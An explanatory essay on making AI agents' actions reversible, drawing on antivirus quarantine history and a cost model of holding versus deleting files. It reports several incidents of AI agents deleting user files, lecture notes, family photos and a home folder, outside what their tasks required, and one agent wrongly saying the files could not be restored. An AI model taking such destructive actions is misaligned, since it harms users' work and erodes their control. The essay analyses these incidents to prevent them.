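# Quarantine instead of deletion: reversible actions for AI agents

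## What makes an action reversible

An action on a computer is reversible if someone can later put things back the way they were. For decades, antivirus programs have usually moved suspicious files to a holding area instead of deleting them immediately, because some of those files turn out to be harmless and users can then recover them. People who build AI agents now face the same choice. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are programs and services that read or change things outside the model, such as files, mailboxes and cloud servers. Agents also make mistakes, and the harm from a mistake depends a good deal on whether anyone can undo it.

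In early November 2026, William Baude, a professor of constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. When he returned from lunch, he found a message in which Claude admitted deleting files. The deleted files included the final syllabus for his autumn course and his lecture notes from 2023, according to Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), a Saudi newspaper report. Claude had found one faulty page reference but made no edits. Its message said the files could not be restored, according to the Polish translation in PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026). But Claude also suggested trying the cloud storage service Dropbox, Al Watan adds, and Baude recovered everything from there. He still told the story, as what Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* calls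 a public service announcement.

Three weeks earlier, an AI agent reportedly deleted a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*, the Swedish edition of an MTV reality competition. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given the agent access to the server that held the finished edit. A backup existed but had failed. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relays the claim that hundreds of days of work were lost. The premiere was five weeks away, on 22 November, according to the dates in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026).

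The agent's role in the loss is disputed. TV4, the broadcaster, first described a technical breakdown and knew of no AI involvement. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reported on 15 October that TV4 had since investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. TV4 had not withdrawn that denial by 19 October, when Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, quoted its programme director as saying that the raw footage had survived. Editors could therefore cut the season again, and TV4 moved the launch to 2027.

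Who gave the command has little effect on whether an action is reversible. If a tired editor had deleted the season, the loss would have been just as final, because the backup failed. Baude's files and Mastiff's edit both vanished from the place where people worked on them, and the difference was whether a recoverable copy existed elsewhere.

### Tool calls and the terms of recovery

A language model on its own produces only text. It can delete something when the software around it treats part of that text as a request to a program, known as a tool call. Permissions determine which calls the software carries out. The investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on a person's own computer, to organize his wife's desktop. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, the job included clearing out temporary Office files, so the agent needed permission to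 delete. That permission also covered other files, and the agent deleted a folder holding about 15 years of family photographs. In a message that Futurism quotes, Claude explained that its script had run "rm -rf", a command that removes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation, on a folder it took to be empty.

Davidov tried Apple's backup program and ordinary disk recovery, and both failed. He got the photographs back because Apple's iCloud storage keeps deleted files for 30 days, as NDTV reported. This is called *soft deletion*. The system marks an item as deleted and hides it, but keeps the data for a set time, called the retention window, which varies by service.

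*Quarantine* resembles soft deletion but has a different purpose. It moves an item to a place where it can do nothing and records the information needed to restore it. For example, an antivirus program isolates a suspect attachment and notes which folder it came from. Soft deletion lets people or programs recover something they chose to delete, while quarantine must also keep a possibly dangerous item from acting while its safety is in doubt.

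After a *purge*, the final removal, the system can no longer restore the item. A scientist named Bucher permanently lost his ChatGPT history when he turned off data sharing, though no agent was involved. OpenAI told him this was a privacy feature, according to IFLScience. That explanation has some merit, because a user who wants private data gone would not want the company to be able to restore it. A system that never purges anything is therefore not ideal.

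A *snapshot* is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment, such as a copy of a customer database that an engineer makes just before an agent edits it. *Rollback* means returning the system to a snapshot or undoing its recorded changes one by one. If the agent garbles the addresses in the database, the engineer can roll it back by loading the copy.

Undoing is itself an action, and an agent can get it wrong. dev.ua's *Sorry, typo* describes a Reddit user's report of asking Claude Opus 5 for a routine backup on a Windows machine. By that account, the agent worked through an interface that writes folder names in Unix style and did not recognize the user's home folder in that form. It reportedly mistook the folder for the remains of a failed backup and deleted it to clean up. The story rests on that one user's post, but the mechanism is plausible and shows why a recovery step needs as much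 care as the step it is meant to correct.

Recoveries also differ in what they achieve. *Restoration* brings back the exact earlier state, as Dropbox did for Baude's syllabus. *Compensation* is a further action that makes up for an effect it cannot erase, such as a refund to a customer whom an agent has overcharged. The customer gets the money back but went without it for a week, and may have missed a rent payment as a result. Recutting *The Challenge* from raw footage is closer to compensation, because viewers will get the season late and perhaps not quite the same, and the editors will do the work twice.

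The line between restoring the earlier state and reaching an outcome the user may accept can be fine. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' tool calls into five classes by how far somebody can undo them, and test some of the obvious remedies. In SQLite, a common database program, they created a table that numbers its rows automatically and then removed it. SQLite kept a small internal table that it had set up for the numbering, now empty. Few users would care, but the leftover table is still a difference from the earlier state, so on their definition the removal falls short of restoration and counts as an outcome that the user may choose to accept.

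### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for calling an action exactly restorable:

1. Somebody or something has recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history that the actor can reach or in a copy made before the action.
2. The actor can already write that state back, without needing another person to step in.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

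All three requirements have to hold. An audit log may list every value an agent has changed, which meets the first requirement, but provide no way to restore them. The requirements also assume that the tool call did what the agent requested, which is true in most of the cases above. For example, Davidov's delete command worked correctly, but the agent was wrong about the folder.

The second requirement ties reversibility to a particular actor. The deletion of Baude's files was reversible for Baude, who had a Dropbox account and knew how to use it. It was reversible for Claude only if Claude could also reach the versions stored by Dropbox, and the message describing the files as unrecoverable suggests that it could not, or did not know that it could. Knowing about a recovery method also matters. Davidov could have used the iCloud feature from the start, but he learned of it only when he called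 Apple. The Swedish production did not meet the first requirement, since there was no usable copy of the edit to restore.

An edit to a private file, one that only its user opens, is easy to reverse if the software has saved the old version, because the user or the agent can write it back. Waghmare and Sufi did this with four file edits and recovered the earlier contents byte for byte. They also examined recorded runs of agents on test tasks and found 59 calls that added text to a file. Only 15 of these met their conditions for a private file with a saved copy. All 15 were restored exactly, but in a simulation that assumed the storage and the authority to use it were available. The result supports the logic of the conditions but doesn't show how often real deployments meet them. The low share of calls that qualified is a reason not to assume that file edits are safe in general.

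An agent's edit is easy to reverse when no one else has changed the file. If a colleague adds a page after the edit, restoring the old version removes that page too. In the experiments, a second person had written to the file in two scenarios. In both, restoring the whole file from its saved copy returned it exactly to its earlier state but lost that person's later work.

A sent email easily meets the first two conditions on the sender's side, because the mail program keeps a copy and the agent can delete the message from the sent folder. However, the agent generally cannot control the recipient's mailbox. Once the recipient has read the message, the third condition can no longer be met, because deleting every stored copy would not remove what the recipient has learned. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the tool offers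 a way to delete the message afterwards.

They are more lenient about notices that a system sends automatically, such as an alert that a shared file has changed. They ignore the alert and judge the action that triggered it by whether somebody can recover the file. This is a convention, and they acknowledge that a reviewer who counted every notification would rate more actions as hard to undo. For example, readers might learn as much from an alert that a document named "redundancies" now exists as they would from an email.

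Revoking a password is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. Suppose an agent in charge of staff accounts cancels an employee's password by mistake. Some systems only mark the password as disabled, so the earlier state is still there. Others overwrite it. Well-built systems store only a scrambled form from which nobody can feasibly work out the password, so an administrator without a copy of that form can issue a new password but cannot reinstate the old one. Even when the old password can be restored, the agent may lack the authority or access to restore it. An organization may let an agent lock accounts but reserve unlocking for a person, and an agent that revokes its own login password loses the access it needs to reverse the change.

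The third condition depends on what happened in the meantime. If the employee slept through the whole episode, nothing happened. But if the payroll program tried to log in with that password overnight and failed, some people's wages will be late even after the password is switched back on. The agent may also have been right to switch it off, because a thief had the password. Restoring the account exactly as it was would then give the thief access again, so deciding whether to reverse an action takes a separate judgment, even when all the conditions are met.

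### Severity and permission

The severity of an action and its reversibility are different quantities. On 12 November 2026, a Microsoft 365 outage left users unable to send or receive email. This kind of outage is reversible in the engineering sense, because the service comes back with its settings and mailboxes intact. But Walter (2026), a lawyer, points out in *When Microsoft Loses Your Email, Don’t Lose Your Mind* that lawyers could still miss notices and instructions from clients. If an agent switched off a hospital's paging system for ten minutes, a patient could die because a doctor never got the call, even if the agent then restored the system with every setting intact.

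The third condition covers part of this, since people outside the system acted, or failed to act, because of its changed state. But an engineer who looks only at the settings will see a complete recovery. Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't treat reversibility as a substitute for severity, because an action can do serious harm before any remedy arrives. An irreversible action can also be harmless, such as sending a one-line thank-you email. A rule based only on reversibility would delay that email but let the paging system go down.

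Permission to take an action does not guarantee that the action can be undone if it turns out to be a mistake. Davidov's agent had the power to delete, but this did not give it the power to restore what it deleted. Conversely, an agent that is told to leave a calendar alone but moves a meeting has disobeyed its orders, even if it completely undoes the change a second later.

Recovery authority can be defined as the permission to restore, alter or purge the copies that recovery depends on. An agent needs some of this authority to repair its own mistakes, but if it has all of it, a single wrong belief about what the original and the backup are could lead it to destroy both.

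After his scare, Davidov advised others not to let Claude "touch anything that is hard to repair." That is sensible advice, but how hard something is to repair depends largely on the arrangements around it. A 30-day rule at Apple made the loss of the photographs repairable, and a working backup would have done the same for a season of television. No such arrangement can take back an email that someone has read. How many of the things that agents do to files, mail and cloud infrastructure can engineers make repairable, and what would that take? For the rest, is it better to make the agent ask first, or to train it so that it seldom does the damage?

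## How antivirus programs came to quarantine files

Early antivirus programs typically offered to repair or delete an infected file. Repair was possible because many viruses of the time attached their code to an existing program or document. If the scanner's makers had studied the virus, the scanner could remove the added code and leave a working file. If they had not, or if the virus had overwritten part of the original, the user had to delete the file or keep it infected.

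Deleting infected files became more harmful as viruses spread into people's own documents. Users could reinstall a deleted program from a disk, but they could recover a deleted thesis only if they had a backup. Macro viruses, which hide in the small programs that users can store inside word-processor or spreadsheet files, caused roughly 80 percent of infections in 1998, according to the Symantec officials in Route Fifty's *Norton AntiVirus 5.0 lets users analyze their viruses*.

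Symantec released Norton AntiVirus 5.0 that year with a new feature called Quarantine, which isolated virus-damaged files that the program could not repair. Every week, Symantec issued new virus definitions, the data a scanner uses to recognize and remove known viruses. The user could wait for an update and then check whether the program could now repair the isolated file. The user could also send the file to Symantec's research centre, after removing any sensitive data.

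Companies could do the same for a whole network with the version for Windows NT servers, which let them set up a "quarantine server" to hold damaged files and files with unknown viruses until someone found a cure. According to South China Morning Post's *Partners release new-look AntiVirus*, administrators who emailed a sample to Symantec could expect a fix within 24 to 48 hours. In a fact sheet from about 1999, Symantec's partner IBM described software that automatically analysed these samples and created a definition to cure the new virus.

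In most of these cases the scanner was right about the infection but couldn't repair the file, so quarantine began partly as a way to wait for information. Quarantine also helps with a *false positive*, a harmless item that a scanner wrongly judges to be harmful, because better definitions can clear such a file just as they can repair an infected one. Electronic Design's *Utility Software Fends Off Internet Threats* (1998) already described the feature as a way to isolate "questionable files", which suggests some doubt about whether the files were infected as well as whether they could be repaired. Deletion then became the last resort. In the manual for Norton Internet Security 2005, Symantec told users to delete a file only if the program could neither repair nor quarantine it.

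Symantec's later software for businesses still reflects the original purpose. By default, it rescans the quarantine when new definitions arrive, then repairs and restores files without involving the user, according to Symantec's *How to manage quarantined items in the Quarantine Folder?*. But files quarantined by mistake are not restored this way, according to Broadcom, which now owns the software. After an administrator reports the mistake and Symantec corrects its definitions, the program rescans the file and no longer flags it. The file still stays in quarantine because the program restores only files it has repaired, and a healthy file needs no repair.

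### From detection to restoration

Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program that comes with Windows, is a good example of how quarantine works because Groot and Schamper reverse-engineered it in *Reverse, Reveal, Recover* (2023) to find out what it stores. Its scanner detects a threat when a file matches a definition or a program behaves like malware. By default, according to Microsoft, Defender then acts without asking the user. A suspect file may belong to a program that is already running, and moving the file would not stop the program. Norton's *Learn more about Quarantine* warns users that quarantining a file also ends any running processes associated with it.

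Defender encrypts the file's contents and stores them in a holding folder. The encryption gives little secrecy, because Microsoft built a fixed key into the program and other researchers had already published it. But it prevents Windows from running the file and scanners from recognizing the stored copy. Symantec's management server uses a simpler method. It flips bits of the file in a fixed pattern, and flipping the same bits again restores the original. Broadcom says this is also meant to keep scanners from recognizing the file.

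Defender keeps the information it needs to identify and restore the file in a separate encrypted record. This includes the file's original path, the name of the threat, the time of detection, and the dates the file was created and last changed. If a user unpacks a zip archive containing several malicious files, Defender can list them all in one record. The record also contains checksums, which are short numbers computed from the data and used to check whether the record has been corrupted.

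The stored copy contains more than the file's contents. Groot and Schamper let Defender quarantine Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords, and then decrypted the stored copy. The program began 204 bytes in, after data about the file's owner and permissions. It was followed by the label that Windows attaches to downloads, which in this case contained the name of the zip archive that Mimikatz had come from. Defender collects all of this with a Windows function intended for backups.

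These details matter because the first of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions is a full record of the earlier state. A plain copy of a payroll spreadsheet would preserve every salary but could lose the list of people allowed to open it. If an agent quarantined the spreadsheet by copying it into a spare folder, the user might get back a file that the whole office could read.

Antivirus programs can reassess quarantined files when better information becomes available. Bitdefender recommends leaving on a setting that rescans the quarantine after each update of its threat data. *Manage Quarantined Files*, from the security company WatchGuard, explains that its software automatically returns a file to its original folder if the company finds that the file was harmless. When an administrator restores a file by hand, the software also restores the file's owner, permissions and related entries in the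 registry, the database in which Windows keeps its settings.

Ivanti's *Manually Restore or Delete Files from Quarantine* lists two cases in which the program doesn't restore a quarantined file automatically and a person has to intervene. In the first, the file came from a USB stick or other removable media, and the program withholds it for security reasons. In the second, the original folder already contains a file with the same name, probably because somebody replaced the missing one, and restoring the old file would overwrite the replacement.

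Before restoring a quarantined file by hand, an administrator must exclude it from future scans, or the scanner will immediately quarantine it again, according to Trend Micro's *Restore quarantined files*. Any automated system that holds items has this problem. If an agent wrongly archives a customer's account as inactive and an employee restores it, the agent will archive it again on its next run unless someone corrects whatever caused the first decision.

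If nobody restores a quarantined file, the program eventually deletes it. WatchGuard keeps malware that it cannot disinfect for seven days and suspicious files for 30. It is reasonable to keep files longer when the program is less sure they are malicious, but an employee on a two-week holiday could miss the whole seven-day window. Defender keeps everything in quarantine for 90 days by default.

Norton limits space instead. By default, its quarantine can hold 5,120 megabytes, though users can remove this limit. Once the quarantine is full, the program automatically deletes newly quarantined items. This rule performs worst in a mass false alarm, when the first harmless files fill the space and the program deletes the ones that follow. Agents often handle much larger files than the typical virus. The finished edit of a television season, like the one Mastiff lost, would almost certainly not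 fit in five gigabytes.

The programs also restrict who can touch the held files. WatchGuard encrypts its quarantine folder and blocks every other process from opening it, and administrators can retrieve files only through the company's management console. This leaves recovery to administrators rather than to other programs on the computer. An AI agent working there could delete documents, but it could not delete the quarantine folder while clearing out large folders it did not recognize.

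### The McAfee failures of 2006 and 2010

On Friday 10 March 2006, the antivirus company McAfee released a set of virus definitions called DAT 4715, which caused its scanners to mistake a wide range of ordinary programs for a low-risk virus called CTX. According to the technology news site The Register, these included Microsoft Excel and parts of Macromedia Flash Player and Google Toolbar. McAfee issued a corrected version within hours, but many scanners had already acted on the false detections.

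The mistake affected computers with different settings, so the outcomes can be compared. The program quarantined files by default, and users who had kept that setting could put their files back. Others had set it to delete infected files automatically. One administrator in that group told The Register about reinstalling Excel, Java and Adobe software by hand, and about losing a collection of small network tools. The administrator had chosen deletion during an earlier scare, "because we felt we may have had a worm at the time", and so had no quarantined copies to restore after the later mistake.

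Nobody assigned these settings at random, and the people who chose deletion may have differed in other ways. Still, the outcomes clearly differed because one group had the files on disk and the other did not. The comparison probably understates the harm deletion can do, since most of the reported losses were programs that their owners could reinstall. McAfee advised people without a quarantined copy to use a backup or System Restore, a Windows feature that returns system files to an earlier state. Neither would help someone who had lost a document they had never backed up.

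Restoring the quarantined files took work too. SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee 4715 DAT False Positive Deletion Reports Follow-up* (2006) collected accounts from administrators, one of whom counted more than 3,700 quarantine events involving 297 file names. Another mistook the first alerts for a virus outbreak and ordered a scan of every machine on the network, which quarantined hundreds more harmless files on each one. The administrator expected to spend many hours restoring them and added, "Thankfully it was not set to delete the files."

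Within days, McAfee had a tool for restoring the files in bulk, and it made the tool generally available by 14 March. Without such a tool, restoring 3,700 files is possible in principle but impractical for an administrator. Agents can also make thousands of changes faster than anyone can review them, so a holding area for their mistakes needs a command that restores a whole batch at once. Wesemann (2006), in *McAfee/NAI rolls bad pattern*, agreed that quarantine made recovery considerably faster, but warned that things could "get messy pretty quickly" if a scanner quarantined vital components.

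On 21 April 2010 McAfee released DAT 5958, a virus definition update that misidentified svchost.exe as a virus. Svchost.exe is a core Windows program that runs many background services, including networking. Malware often disguises itself as one of these services, so scanners have good reason to examine what svchost.exe is running. But the faulty update led McAfee's software to quarantine svchost.exe itself, as BetaNews' *One very false positive* explains.

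Computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3 restarted repeatedly and lost their network connections. The victims included police in Kansas City, a university hospital in Kansas and about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals, according to The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010). Many of the affected organizations managed their scanners from a central console, which had helped the faulty definitions spread quickly but could not reverse them because the broken machines were off the network. Bruneau (2010) reported in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* that in most cases someone had to apply the fix at each computer. One reader expected to visit 1,000 machines with a USB stick.

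McAfee told customers to download a repair tool on a working computer and carry it to each broken one on a USB stick, but BetaNews pointed out that Windows also relied on svchost.exe to run USB drives. The tool first stopped the scanner from repeating the false detection. Then it looked for a spare svchost.exe in two folders where Windows keeps copies of its own files. It tried the quarantine only if neither folder had one, according to the McAfee instructions in ABC13's *McAfee issues manual fix* (2010).

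Some administrators repaired computers remotely. A reader named Jim told Bruneau about putting the fix in a startup script that each machine fetched from the network. This worked mostly on computers where the scanner had blocked svchost.exe but left it in place. Machines missing the file could not reach the network to fetch the script. Quarantining the file therefore made some machines harder to repair than blocking it would have.

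A quarantined svchost.exe met the first of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, because the scanner had kept the file, but failed the second, because administrators could not restore it remotely. An agent that manages a server remotely could cause the same problem by quarantining a network configuration file that looks unused. The file would be intact, but the agent would lose its connection to the server and could not put the file back. Before moving anything, the agent needs to know what depends on the item, and somebody needs a way into the server that works without it. For office computers, Bruneau mentioned one such way, Intel's vPro, which lets administrators repair some machines remotely.

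Other precautions reduce the chance of such a failure or the number of machines it reaches. Antivirus companies keep lists of known good files that their scanners should leave alone, although The Register noted that McAfee's list had either failed in this case or not been used. Norton now prevents users from manually quarantining Windows application files. Another of Bruneau's readers tested each new set of definitions on a small group of computers before sending it to the rest. This would suit agents well, since they can try a clean-up rule on ten files before applying it to ten thousand.

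BetaNews thought permanent damage was unlikely and that customers had lost a few days of working time, but probably not their work. That would be a successful recovery for an office, but a day without computers could cause real harm at a hospital.

### The deleted shortcuts of 2023

By 2023 Microsoft Defender's quarantine had all the features that Groot and Schamper found in it, but Defender could also remove files in other ways. Its attack surface reduction rules block types of behaviour that attackers often use, such as an Office macro calling certain Windows functions. On 13 January that year, a faulty update caused the rule against those calls to match ordinary shortcuts, the small files behind the icons in the Start menu and on the taskbar, and Defender deleted the shortcuts without quarantining them.

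The programs that the shortcuts opened were still there, and the error affected only customers who had set the rule to block what it found. Microsoft also offers an audit mode, in which a rule records its matches without acting on them. In *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, Woodgate (2023) told customers to install a corrected update, which stopped the deletions but did not restore the lost shortcuts. Microsoft published a separate script that created new shortcuts for a list of programs. The list covered what Woodgate called a "significant sub-set" of the affected applications, and administrators could add others.

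Such a script only approximates the earlier state. It can create a shortcut to Excel, but it has no record that an accountant had set hers to open a particular workbook. Ten days after the error, Microsoft was on the fifth version of the script, which began by trying to recover the original shortcuts from Volume Shadow Copy, the Windows service that makes snapshots of a disk. This restored some users' shortcuts exactly, but only if the service happened to have saved them.

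The rule bypassed Defender's quarantine. A holding area protects only the items that pass through it, so its designers have to find every way a file can be lost. This is harder for agents than for antivirus programs, because an agent usually has many ways to do the same thing. A developer might give it a delete tool that moves files to a holding folder, but if the agent can also run commands, it can remove the same files with "rm". On a Mac, files that a user drags to the Trash stay there until someone empties it, but the command that deleted Davidov's photographs skips the Trash.

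An agent can also lose a file without deleting it, by overwriting a report with an empty document or saving a new spreadsheet under the name of an old one. A quarantine triggered only by delete commands will not save the original in either case.

### Releasing real malware

A quarantine that makes files easy to restore also lets users easily restore harmful ones by mistake. Norton's *Act on quarantined risks or threats* warns that restoring a file "poses a high security risk" and requires advanced knowledge. Microsoft's Defender app lets users allow a threat they think is safe, but Microsoft cautions that this also lets through any later file containing the same threat.

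In March 2023, customers of 3CX, which makes office phone software, had to make this judgment. Hackers linked to North Korea had hidden malicious code in the company's desktop app. From 22 March, security software from SentinelOne (2023) detected the app's suspicious behaviour, stopped the altered installers from running and quarantined them by default. The app came from 3CX itself and had a valid digital signature, so the alerts looked like false positives. TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack* reports that some customers complained on 3CX's user forum, where moderators appeared to blame SentinelOne.

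3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, had seen a warning too. In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, Galea said that security programs flagged the app "quite frequently", and the company did not take this alert very seriously. It did check the app on VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus programs, and none of them flagged it. On 29 March the security firm CrowdStrike reported the attack publicly, and 3CX then told its customers to uninstall the app.

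Years of false positives had made a correct alert easy to dismiss. The second opinion was also weaker than it looked, because many scanners mainly compare files with known malware, and this malware was new. SentinelOne had instead judged the app by what it did. Evidence for releasing a file should address the reason for holding it, and a clean result from a different kind of test may not. Similarly, if an agent that manages a mailbox receives an email saying that the filter held an attachment by mistake, the agent has learned only that someone wants the attachment released.

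Customers who left the app in quarantine went without it for about a week, until better information confirmed the verdict. It is unclear how many restored it. Elastic, another security company, told its customers not to create exceptions for the alerts. Later in the attack, the altered app could download a program that collected information about the computer and data from its web browser. A customer who had released the app could still quarantine it again or uninstall it, but neither step would take back data the attackers had already received.

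## When holding an item is better than deleting it

Keeping a file that nobody wants usually costs very little, and losing one that somebody needs can cost a lot. That is most of the case for quarantine, but it fails when the held copy is itself dangerous, illegal or expensive to keep. A comparison of expected costs helps to tell these cases apart. Suppose an agent must either delete an item or hold it, and let

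- *p* be the chance that somebody turns out to want the item,
- *L* the loss if somebody wants it and it is gone,
- *r* the cost of doing without a wanted item for a while and then restoring it,
- *k* the cost of keeping any item, such as storage,
- *h* the harm from keeping an item that should have gone.

Deletion costs *pL* on average, because it does damage only when somebody wanted the item. Holding always costs *k*. It also costs *r* if somebody wants the item and *h* if nobody does, which makes *k* + *pr* + (1 − *p*)*h* on average. Holding is therefore cheaper when

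*k* + *pr* + (1 − *p*)*h* < *pL*

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives *k* + *h* < *p*(*L* − *r* + *h*). As long as *L* − *r* + *h* is positive, holding wins when

*p* > (*k* + *h*) / (*L* − *r* + *h*)

Suppose a professor would need $10,000 worth of time to rewrite a set of lecture notes, but only $50 worth to find and restore them from quarantine. Storage costs 10 cents, and the clutter of an unwanted copy does one cent of harm. Holding the notes is then better than deleting them if the chance that someone wants them is above 0.11 / 9,950.01, or about 1 in 90,000. An agent should therefore delete them outright only if it can be about 99.999 percent sure that nobody wants them. These prices are invented, but large errors in them would not change the conclusion. If the notes were worth only $1,000, the threshold would still be about 1 in 8,600.

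Agents seldom have grounds for that much confidence. Davidov's agent mistook a folder of family photographs for an empty one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested for a similar mistake with 16 requests involving folders, accounts and other records. In one, a user asked the agent to delete a folder and said it was empty, though the folder's record showed one item. Among 27 older agents that nearly always acted when the user's claim was true, the average agent went ahead in 28 percent of runs when it was false. Three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, never went ahead on a false claim. The 28 percent is not an estimate of *p*, since the experimenters made the claims false on purpose, but an agent with even a small fraction of that error rate would be far above a threshold of 1 in 90,000.

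### When the file is needed all the time

Holding saves money only if restoring a wanted item costs less than losing it. Suppose *r* equals *L*, because all the damage happens while the item is missing. Holding then costs *k* + *pL* + (1 − *p*)*h*, which is more than *pL* for any value of *p*. With the numbers above, the threshold becomes 0.11 / 0.01, or 11, which no probability can reach. A file that a computer needs to run comes close to this case, as when McAfee's scanner quarantined part of Windows on customers' computers in 2010.

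That doesn't make deletion a good idea for such a file. It means that the agent should consider leaving the file where it is. If an unwanted item does harm *H* when left in place, leaving it costs (1 − *p*)*H*, and holding is cheaper than leaving it only when

*p* < (*H* − *h* − *k*) / (*H* − *h* + *r*)

For the lecture notes, *H* might be 50 cents of clutter. The agent should then hold them if *p* is between about 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 130, and leave them alone if it is higher. A suspected virus could do, say, $5,000 of damage if left in place. With the other numbers unchanged, holding it is better than leaving it until the agent is about 99 percent sure that the file is harmless and wanted. It is therefore reasonable for antivirus programs to quarantine files on suspicion, but an agent that tidies a desktop should mostly leave files alone.

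### The value of waiting for information

The formula assumes that anyone who wants the item will notice it is missing before the purge. If the chance of this is *q*, holding saves *L* − *r* only in that fraction of cases, and the threshold rises to (*k* + *h*) / (*q*(*L* − *r*) + *h*). When *q* is zero, holding only delays the deletion. If the professor has only a 1 percent chance of noticing in time that the notes are gone, the threshold rises from 1 in 90,000 to about 1 in 900.

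Economists worked out the value of this kind of delay in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, considered developers who can build in an untouched valley next year as easily as this year, but can't restore it if it later proves more valuable wild. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they care only about the average result and not about risk.

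Suppose an old customer database costs $200 to keep permanently, and there is a 1 percent chance that somebody will need it, in which case losing it would cost $10,000. Deleting it costs $100 on average, which is less than the cost of keeping it. But suppose the agent can hold the database for a month for $1, and the sales department will say by then whether it needs it. The agent then pays the $200 only in the 1 percent of cases where the answer is yes, so holding the database first costs $3 on average. The OECD calls the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value". Some impact penalties, which reduce an agent's reward for its side effects, are designed to create a similar preference for keeping options open.

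*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) sets out the assumptions behind the original results. The future benefits must be uncertain, the action must be irreversible, and the person deciding must be able to learn something by waiting. Also, either the choice must be all-or-nothing or the benefits must be linear, meaning that each extra unit is worth the same as the last. Waiting can then be the best choice even though it costs something, but not if it costs too much. If holding the database for a month cost $150, the agent should delete it now.

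The results apply well to deleting a single file, which is an all-or-nothing choice. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions need changing when the choice is a matter of degree, as it is when an agent decides how much of a ten-year archive to delete. Other economists, starting with Epstein in an influential 1980 paper, had argued on separate grounds that the effect often fails for such choices. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher disagree, arguing that somebody who expects to learn more will usually still choose the more flexible option, and that the two real exceptions they discuss are probably unimportant in practice.

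People seem to behave roughly as the theory recommends. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) gave people choices framed as investments and found strong support for Henry's result. This doesn't establish whether AI agents do the same, and an agent may not need to wait, because it can often look up more information. In another of their experiments, Zhao and colleagues asked agents to cancel the flight reservation of a "Sophia Silva". The search displayed one reservation but reported two matches. With its reasoning effort set to low, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b looked at the second reservation in under 10 percent of runs. At high effort, it looked in over 90 percent of runs and cancelled a reservation in fewer than 5 percent. It still cancelled almost every time when there was only one match.

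Checking before acting helps only if the agent's tools can reveal the problem. When the search returned one reservation and gave no sign of the other, the three newer models acted in 93 to 100 percent of runs. An agent that sees only one reservation has good reason to be confident, but it may still cancel the wrong person's flight. The rate at which similar actions have turned out to be mistakes is therefore a better estimate of *p* than the agent's own confidence.

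### Leaked secrets and full disks

The lecture notes were an easy case because *k* and *h* were tiny. Suppose instead that an agent finds a spreadsheet of customers' passwords on a drive the whole company can read, and that a surviving copy would do $20,000 of harm if nobody needs it. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold rises to 67 percent, so the agent should delete the spreadsheet unless the chance that somebody needs it is higher than that.

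But *h* depends on where the agent puts the file. If it moves the spreadsheet to an encrypted folder that only one administrator can open, most of the harm disappears and holding becomes attractive again. *h* should also include only the harm that deletion would prevent. If the passwords spent a week on a public website, strangers may already have copied them, and deleting the company's copy won't help. Changing the passwords would help, and would also make the old spreadsheet fairly safe to keep.

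A full disk raises *k* instead. Suppose a company's order database will stop within the hour unless an agent frees some space. Moving old files to a holding folder on the same disk frees none. If keeping a large file worth $10,000 would add $500 to the cost of the outage, the threshold is about 5 percent, and the agent should delete the file if it is less likely than that to matter. If the agent can move the files to another disk, *k* falls back to the price of storage. It makes sense to set up that second disk before the first one fills.

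The number of files an agent clears doesn't by itself change whether holding them is better than deleting them, because it multiplies the cost of holding and the expected loss from deletion equally. An agent that clears 5,000 files an hour and holds them all at 10 cents each will spend $12,000 a day. If each file has a 1 in 90,000 chance of being worth $10,000 to somebody, deletion will destroy one such file about every 18 hours, for an expected loss of about $13,300 a day.

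The kind of file does change the answer. Suppose most of the 5,000 are temporary files that a program could recreate for a dollar, and that restoring one from the holding area costs 50 cents. The threshold is then about 22 percent, and the agent should delete them. It needs to be right about the category, however, because a faulty rule will misjudge thousands of files in the same way. The expected loss per file may be no higher than with scattered errors, but the losses happen together, and a business that could absorb one missing invoice a week might not survive losing all of them at once. Holding the first few batches under any new rule protects against this at little cost.

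### Duties to erase and duties to keep

The law sometimes determines whether an item may be held. Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives people a right to have an organization erase their personal data "without undue delay" on certain grounds, including when the organization no longer needs the data, when it processed them unlawfully, or when the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis remains. Regulators can fine a company that violates this right up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It would be wrong to enter the likely fine as *h* and keep the data whenever the calculation favours holding, because the duty to erase rules out holding except where the law allows it.

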